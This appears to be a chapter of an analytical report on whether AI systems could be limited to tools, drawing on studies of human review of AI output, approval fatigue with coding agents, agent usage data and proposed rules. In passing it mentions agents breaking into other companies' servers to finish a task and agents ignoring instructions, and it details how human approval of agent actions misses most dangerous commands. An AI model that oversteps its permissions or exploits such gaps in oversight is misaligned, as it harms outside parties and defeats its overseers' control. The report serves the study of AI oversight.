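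Patients may still benefit overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from 20 randomised trials that AI raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points while it is in use. After the software arrived at the Polish centres, 734 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the study used it. If detection rose by 8.1 points in those and fell by 6 points in the rest, the average gain would be about 1.5 points. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different studies, but it suggests that loss of skill could cancel most, but not all, of the benefit.

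### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

This is a demanding comparison. If a person is right 70 percent of the time, an AI 90 percent, and the two together 80 percent, the combination counts as a loss because the AI does better alone, even though the person gained from its help. A trial described by Sánchez had a similar result. Fifty doctors worked on difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

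Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the task was to make a decision and much better results when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. A person and an AI together also did better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. A person who is better at the task can probably tell more easily which suggestions to reject.

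Approving or rejecting a proposal is a decision, so the less favourable results apply here. They suggest that giving people the final say could increase E wherever the AI is more accurate than they are. The results are weaker evidence about M, the harm from misalignment, because the experiments measured average performance. An approver who makes ordinary outcomes slightly worse could still be worth having if they stop one disastrous command.

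The experiments also predate current models and may not have given people enough chance to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls on researchers to pay more attention to how people learn from working with AI. For example, a radiologist who never finds out which suggestions were wrong has little chance to learn when to distrust them.

### Approving an agent's steps

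Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93 percent.

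A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are harmful. An attentive reviewer who catches 90 percent of the harmful ones lets one through, while a reviewer who approves by habit and catches 40 percent lets six through. In the first section's formula, m, the fraction of misalignment harm that remains, would be 0.1 with the attentive reviewer and 0.6 with the habitual one.

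If the attentive reviewer also mistakenly rejects 2 percent of the 990 harmless proposals, there would be about 20 false alarms and 9 correct rejections. The overall approval rate would be 97 percent, the same as among Claude Code's users. About two thirds of this reviewer's rejections would be mistakes, which may help explain why people stop checking so carefully.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6 percent of the testers rejected. They caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate of 13.6 percent, between eight and nine of the ten harmful proposals in the example would get through.

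Auto mode, the automatic checker from the Siren tests, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Using both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught about 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed and 15 percent of those it blocked. The 5 percent figure is based on only six catches, but it suggests that people often miss the same dangers as the program, so a second check may add less than its catch rate implies.

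The test may make people look worse at checking than they are, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The finding that attention declines over a session is more convincing, because the testers all did the same kind of work.

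Many users had already stopped approving each step. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with every permission check off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. It still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

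Experience changes how people supervise an AI agent. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, which found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with at least 750 did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, versus 5 percent for newer users.

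Users may have been moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that some users may simply have been adjusting the settings to their taste. Watching for trouble can make better use of users' attention, but it protects less against an action that takes effect at once, such as deleting a database.

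### Twice the output, less reading

Programmers also check finished work. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. The company's technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

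Total volume more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is evidence that the checking was adequate, because developers should have had to undo more changes if less careful review had let through far more broken code. He et al. also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

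Reverts are an incomplete measure of faults, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. Developers often repair faults with a further change instead. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had risen by an estimated factor of 2.6, against 1.8 for all pull requests, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. Security holes and hard-to-maintain code may cause no trouble for years, and fewer people will find them early if fewer read the code.

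The number of failures can also grow while their share of changes stays the same. A company that makes twice as many changes and reverts the same percentage has twice as many failures to deal with. In the earlier example, if the agent doubled its output to 2,000 proposals and its reviewer went from checking them carefully to approving them out of habit, 12 harmful proposals would get through instead of one.

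The revert rate also doesn't show whether human checking was what maintained quality. The AI programs that reviewed most of the code may have caught faults that people missed, or the new code may have had fewer faults before review. The company's experience is therefore stronger evidence that people and machines can maintain quality together than that human checking can do so alone. The case was also unusually favourable, because the company set no limits on spending for AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

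*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found a decline in human review, in pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, they received 36 percent as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as code did in early 2024. The rate for other pull requests also fell, to 46 percent of the earlier level, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers with more AI-written code to read may have had less time for everything else, and some of the other pull requests may have involved undetected AI use.

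### When checking works

People check best when they have few decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of requests to approve single commands, but 39 percent of the agent's plans. Many of those rejections are probably about taste and not danger, but they show that people read plans and feel free to refuse them. Having few decisions to make isn't enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

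Checking also has to be easy. When mammography software marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can look at it and decide within seconds. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. A written diagnosis from GPT-4 is harder to check because the doctor has to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests this difference explains why AI helped in one case and not in the other, though nobody has tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its answers get harder to verify.

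Developers can sometimes make checking easier. The programmer in the first section could have found the fault in the discount patch by trying a $60 order, which should come to $54. That test takes a few seconds and does not require reading the code.

The checker should also be someone who could have done the task. The most experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, and in Vaccaro's analysis human-AI combinations worked best when the person was more accurate than the AI. Yudkowsky's objection that people can't check plans they don't understand is the extreme case. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, fewer checkers will meet this condition, and the Polish results suggest that some may lose their skills by using the tools. Employers could have staff do part of the work unaided and test them with planted errors, although keeping skilled reviewers costs money.

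Requiring a person to approve every action would use up their attention on thousands of harmless steps. This is another reason to reserve human approval for consequential actions and leave the rest to automatic checks, although such a system would be a supervised agent rather than a tool.

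## Market and usage data on why developers build agents

Having a person approve an agent's actions takes time and adds wages, so companies have a commercial reason to remove that person. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restricting AI systems to tools would be unstable partly for this reason. Customers will pay more for agents because agents replace the slow human step between an answer and a result. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose what to learn from and how long to think.

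If both claims are true, few developers will give up agents voluntarily. The share of systems that follow the restriction (c in the first section's formula) would then depend on whether rules can make developers comply despite market pressure.

### The slow human step

Customers usually want an outcome, but a tool only gives them advice and leaves them to act on it. In Gwern's examples, people who ask Google Maps for a route want to be at their destination, and investors who ask for a stock tip want to make money.

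Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much that remaining work can slow things down. If a fraction p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

The speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however large s becomes. If human review takes half of the cycle, p is 0.5, so perfect automation of everything else at most doubles the speed. Gwern applies this limit to a trading firm in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, and notes that a rival without an overseer doesn't have it. Gwern therefore finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising, since no firm in that business could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable.

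Human review also becomes a bigger obstacle as the AI improves. In a hypothetical job, the AI's part and the human review each take 30 minutes at first.

| Speed of the AI's part | Time with review | Time without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at first | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 30.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 101 times |

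Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that, if recent trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual decline, a job that needs $10 of computing and $10 of human review today would need about 16 cents of computing after three years, and review would make up 98 percent of the bill. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still require people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

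Amdahl's law applies to the time one job takes. A company willing to pay many reviewers can have them work on different jobs at once, so slow review need not limit its total output. Delay is decisive in high-speed trading and in defending a network against an automated attack. It matters much less for a contract that nobody will sign until next week, where the reviewer's wages are the larger concern.

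Those wages are worth paying only if the reviewer catches enough harmful commands. Suppose a programmer whose time costs $60 an hour spends ten seconds checking each command, so each check costs about 17 cents. If one command in 1,000 would cause $1,000 of damage, and the programmer catches 13.6 percent of those, as Anthropic's testers did, each check prevents about 14 cents of damage on average, and the company would do better to drop the checks. If the programmer caught half of the harmful commands, each check would prevent 50 cents of damage and be worth keeping.

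But a company normally counts only its own losses. If outsiders bore $900 of the $1,000 loss, even the better reviewer would save the company only 5 cents per check. The company would still have a reason to drop the checks, even though doing so would leave the company and outsiders worse off overall. This is the usual economic case for making companies liable for harm to others or requiring them to take precautions. It applies to agents because they can damage other people's systems, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

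A reviewer can also make results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players let the programs propose moves and picked among them. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Vaccaro's analysis similarly found that adding a person tends to worsen results when the AI is more accurate than the person. But chess is unusually favourable to the machine, because everyone agrees on the goal and each game soon produces a clear result. A company whose agent drafts contracts may not learn for years whether a lawyer's review improved them.

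Armed forces face a harsher form of the same competition. Gwern reports that the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. An army that expects its enemy to let weapons act without human approval has a strong reason to do the same, even if it has promised not to.

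### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence the more important one. A tool learns from whatever data its designers give it, while an agent can look for the data it would learn the most from.

In an invented example, a laboratory wants to find the melting point of a new alloy to within one degree, and knows only that it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If the laboratory fixes all its tests in advance, it needs about 1,000, one for each degree, but if it chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 500 degrees, halve the remaining range each time, and finish in ten. More generally, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to a fraction ε is proportional to 1/ε for a fixed plan and to the logarithm of 1/ε for an adaptive one. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form for simple problems. The gains are usually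 smaller in messy ones.

Some skills hardly appear in passive data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains few successes to learn from. An arm can improve if it makes the movement it currently rates best and adjusts based on the result. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go program from the first section. It first learned to predict moves in games between people, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

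Gwern lists similar choices at every level of an AI system: which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a question, which examples to train on, how to design the network, and what to try in the outside world. AI now plays a growing part in the design work. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes two disclosures by leading laboratories, in one week of September, that AI is increasingly building the next version of itself. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A laboratory that gave up agents would lose their help with research as well as the revenue from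 selling them.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, as a tool would. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also compares only performance, and a customer might sensibly prefer a slightly less capable tool to an agent that occasionally deletes a database.

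A no-actions limit would still allow most of the choices on Gwern's list. A chatbot that thinks longer about a hard question has no more access to files or bank accounts than one that answers at once, and AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a system to make such choices, so the argument is a strong objection to a no-goals limit, which would forbid rewarding a model for results. It is an objection to a no-actions limit only when the useful data lie outside the computer. Even then, people could run the experiments a system requests, as the Scientist AI proposal suggests, although Amdahl's law would apply to them too.

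The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about where intelligence comes from. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't argue that humans must always stay in the loop. But he thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a very large model to predict static data. His example is GPT-3.5, a model behind the original ChatGPT. By his account, 99.9 percent of the computation went into building the predictor, and a light "adapter" then made it a useful chatbot. On this view, tools and agents have different roles and do not compete, because the predictor supplies most of the intelligence and an agent may direct how it is used.

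The 99.9 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A small part of the computation can produce a large part of the usefulness, just as a short period of hospital training can turn someone with years of study into a working doctor. The figure also describes a model from 2022, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if good training data run short, models could learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world, which would strengthen Gwern's argument.

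Even if Barak is right, restricting AI systems to tools achieves little. His argument suggests that society could have very capable tools, but a small added program, like Tallinn's master program, would easily turn them into agents.

### Narrow systems that lead their field

Weather forecasting is one field in which a tool competes successfully. Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts only storms' paths and strength. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. In September 2026, the meteorologist Michael Lowry found that the model had so far predicted that season's storm tracks better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead. He found that it had predicted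 storm strength about as well as they had.

Gwern's argument about learning applies only weakly to weather forecasting, because a forecast does not change the storm. A model can therefore learn what it needs from past satellite and weather station records. Gwern points out that Google Maps, by contrast, changes the traffic it predicts because drivers follow its directions, which can even make congestion worse. Prediction from static data should work best where the prediction does not affect the outcome, as with weather or the shape of a molecule, and less well where people react to it.

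The hurricane model also has unusual funding. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, paid to develop it, and US taxpayers fund the center that uses it. Hospitals and public health services pay for the software that marks tumours and polyps in the trials described earlier. These organisations employ experts who know what to do with a prediction and would remain responsible for the decision anyway, so they don't need software that orders an evacuation or performs an operation.

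Many other customers have no such experts. A shopkeeper who cannot write software gets limited value from a tool that explains how to build a website and much more from an agent that builds one. The success of narrow systems shows that Drexler's economy of bounded services can work in some fields, but these tend to be fields where somebody already pays skilled people to act on the output.

### What agents do in practice

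Agents reach files, websites and accounts through add-on functions, which developers also call tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used*, collected 177,436 of these functions to find out what people equip agents to do. They all use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects agents to other software. Developers can use the standard to publish packages of functions, such as functions that search a company's calendar and add appointments to it.

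Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, began with 73,338 possible packages on two public sites and used a language model to remove those that were not what they appeared to be, which left 19,388. The model then labelled each function by whether it reads information, analyses it or changes something. To check the labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 functions, and their labels matched the model's 81 percent of the time. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the packages to monthly download records from November 2024 to February 2026.

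| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that change something | 27% | 65% |
| The same, counting only packages from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose functions, such as control of a web browser | 41% | 50% |

Monthly downloads of all kinds rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million little more than a year later. Functions that can make payments were still a small part of the total, but the number of packages that included one grew from 47 to 1,578. Agents are also helping to extend what agents can do. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of the packages created in January 2025 and 62 percent of those created in February 2026.

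This is direct evidence of a move from reading to acting, and it supports Gwern's view of what customers want. But most of it comes from one industry, since packages mainly for software and other IT work made up 90 percent of downloads. In the highest-stakes occupations, the functions usually handled the less consequential parts of the job, such as processing a medical image rather than authorising a prescription.

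Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because a developer may download a package once and use it a thousand times, or never. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The data also leave out the ready-made connections that ordinary users switch on in a chatbot. The calculation assumes that anyone who downloads a package uses every function in it, so a package with one function for reading and three for acting counts as three quarters acting. The study covers only add-ons for AI systems that can already call functions, so it shows what people want from agents once they have them, but not whether agents are replacing chatbots.

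Revenue would be a better test of demand, but it is hard to divide between agents and conversation because a subscription to ChatGPT or Claude pays for both. Stein cites a study that offers a rough substitute, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. By late 2025, requests in which models called outside functions accounted for about 15 percent of the tokens it handled. Customers there pay by the token, so agents may have brought in a similar share of revenue. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because prices vary between models and some of those functions only look things up. It is also a year old, in a market that has grown quickly. Agents were probably a growing minority of sales at that time.

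Companies that charge by the token have their own reason to promote agents. An agent that spends an hour on a programming job may use hundreds of times as many tokens as a chatbot that answers one question about it. If customers will pay for the result, the company earns more from each of them.

### Developers who limit their own agents

Market incentives also favour some limits on autonomy. Stein cites a survey in which 68 percent of organisations using agents said they restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that continues for hundreds of steps after a mistake can waste money and annoy customers, even if it harms nobody else.

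For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers about how they handle such problems. All built agents at IBM, each for a different product team, in areas such as customer support and information technology. Each developer ranked five risks to their product, then took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls against both. Many of those controls made the product less of an agent.

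| Change to the agent | Developers who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing some of its steps or answers in advance | 15 of 35 | A set workflow in place of a plan that the agent makes up |
| Limiting what it could reach | 8 of 35 | Functions with one specific purpose each |
| Requiring a person to confirm or revise its actions | 7 of 35 | Confirmation before it runs a delete command |
| Simplifying its goals | 5 of 35 | Easier problems, or a smaller range of them |

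These developers moved part of the way towards tools without any law requiring it, but they did so reluctantly. Twelve described a trade-off between safety measures and performance, and one said that the more a developer limits an agent, the less valuable it becomes. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering effort needed to build and maintain the controls, and ten said that this work competed with other business priorities.

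The interviews also suggest that the market is likely to neglect harms that, as in the example of the $1,000 mistake, fall mostly on people outside the company. The developers prioritized failures that could lose them customers, break the product or breach a regulation, and paid less attention to users' privacy and job losses.

The counts don't measure how common each practice is in the industry. Lee and colleagues recruited only people at one company who had already worked on reducing risks, and a developer who didn't mention a control may still have used it. A start-up with less to lose might impose fewer limits than IBM.

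### More code than software

The growth in agents' use may also overstate their value to the companies that use them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads of the software did not rise to match.

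Amdahl's law offers one explanation. An increase of 180 percent makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If releases rise by a factor of 1.3, then:

1.3 = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/2.8]

This gives p = 0.36, so the figures would fit a process in which coding takes about a third of the time and people spend the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent. The calculation is rough because it uses the top of the range for coding activity and treats activity as speed. Some of the extra code may also have been unnecessary.

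The result can support opposite conclusions about the restriction. If agents add much code but little finished software, society would lose less by giving them up than their popularity implies. But if a company sees that review and testing are holding back its releases, it has a reason to automate those steps too. The software company that doubled its output, for example, gave most of its code review to AI programs. The small gain in releases is therefore a poor reason to expect demand for agents to fade on its own.

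### A company's code and a proposed law

If the market favours agents, a restriction has to come from companies that accept a disadvantage or from governments that apply the restriction to everybody. Two proposals from September 2026 illustrate these approaches, although neither would limit AI to tools.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). THE Journal reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft,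 a model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task if it can succeed only by working around the rules.

Those priorities resemble Herd's standing orders, which put shutdown first and the current task last. Microsoft's priorities apply to how an agent behaves, so the company could follow its code fully and still sell agents. A model that followed the code would have reported an impossible ExploitGym task instead of breaking into another company's servers. But the code depends on Microsoft's ability to train models that obey it, and OpenAI's agents ignored their instructions.

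The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

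| | Microsoft's draft code | Ban Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Microsoft | Every person and organisation under US law |
| What it mainly limits | How models behave towards the people in charge | How capable models may be |
| Treatment of agents | Allowed, if they accept human control | Banned if capable enough, as equally capable tools would be |
| Enforcement | By Microsoft | By a new department, with up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" |
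| Status in December 2026 | Draft | Bill before Congress |

The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, including for internal use. It defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait the bill lists. By their own description, the leading models would be illegal. Reason points out that the word "automate" has no qualifier, though one could dispute whether doubling the rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research.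 The magazine also criticises the bill for never defining recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and for imposing criminal penalties on reckless as well as intentional violations.

The objection about existing models seems correct, judging by the quoted text. Whether this is a fault depends on what the sponsors want. They also propose pausing advanced development, so they may be willing to withdraw some current models. But a law that depends on what a characteristic "could lead to" would leave developers unsure what they may build, and courts might interpret it much more narrowly or broadly than Congress expected. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republican support.

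The bill limits capability, which is its more important feature for the question of tools and agents. A Scientist AI that worked as well as Bengio hopes would have no goals and take no actions, but the bill would ban it because it would probably exceed human abilities in many fields and speed up AI research. An agent built on a weak model could remain legal while it ran a thousand fraudulent conversations at once. The bill would do more than a restriction to tools about dangerous advice from very capable chatbots, but less about harm from ordinary agents.

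### Whether rules could hold

A company tempted to break a rule will weigh the profit against the penalty and the chance of being caught. If a forbidden agent would earn $500 million and regulators have a one in ten chance of discovering it, a fine has to exceed $5 billion to deter a company that cares only about money. Prison and dissolution could deter it even if detection is poor. Regulators would easily find agents on public sale, since sellers have to advertise them, but agents used inside a laboratory are much easier to hide. Gwern's argument about learning implies that laboratories have much to gain from such agents.

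National laws also don't bind foreign developers. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that the UK also has a bill to ban superintelligence, and that the US sponsors want international agreements and export controls. None of these measures would recall models people have already downloaded, so misuse would be the hardest harm to reduce this way.

Companies could try to agree on limits among themselves, and an invented example shows why they might want to. Two companies each earn $9 billion if both sell only chatbots, and $8 billion if both sell agents, because competition and accidents reduce their profits. If only one sells agents, it earns $12 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Each company earns more by selling agents whatever the other does, so both sell them and earn $8 billion. A binding agreement to sell only chatbots would let each earn $9 billion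 instead.

Competition law exists partly to prevent agreements that benefit competing companies but can harm their customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

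The suit's allegation is unproven, and public statements in favour of slowing down are not obviously an agreement to do so. Even an unsuccessful case could make companies more cautious about discussing a joint limit on agents. A company that adopts its own code, as Microsoft has, runs less legal risk because it needs no agreement with its rivals, but it bears the whole commercial cost. A law avoids both problems within one country because it binds every competitor without requiring them to negotiate with each other.

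Rules may be easier to enforce where an agent's action takes effect. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large financial transfers and legal registrations. A bank could refuse any transfer above a certain amount until the account holder confirmed it on a separate device, regardless of which model requested it or where the model's developer was based. The agent would still do the preceding work at full speed, so the customer would lose little by the delay. If the bank had to refund fraudulent payments, it would also have a commercial reason to keep the rule. Requiring confirmation would not protect a server from an agent that broke into it.
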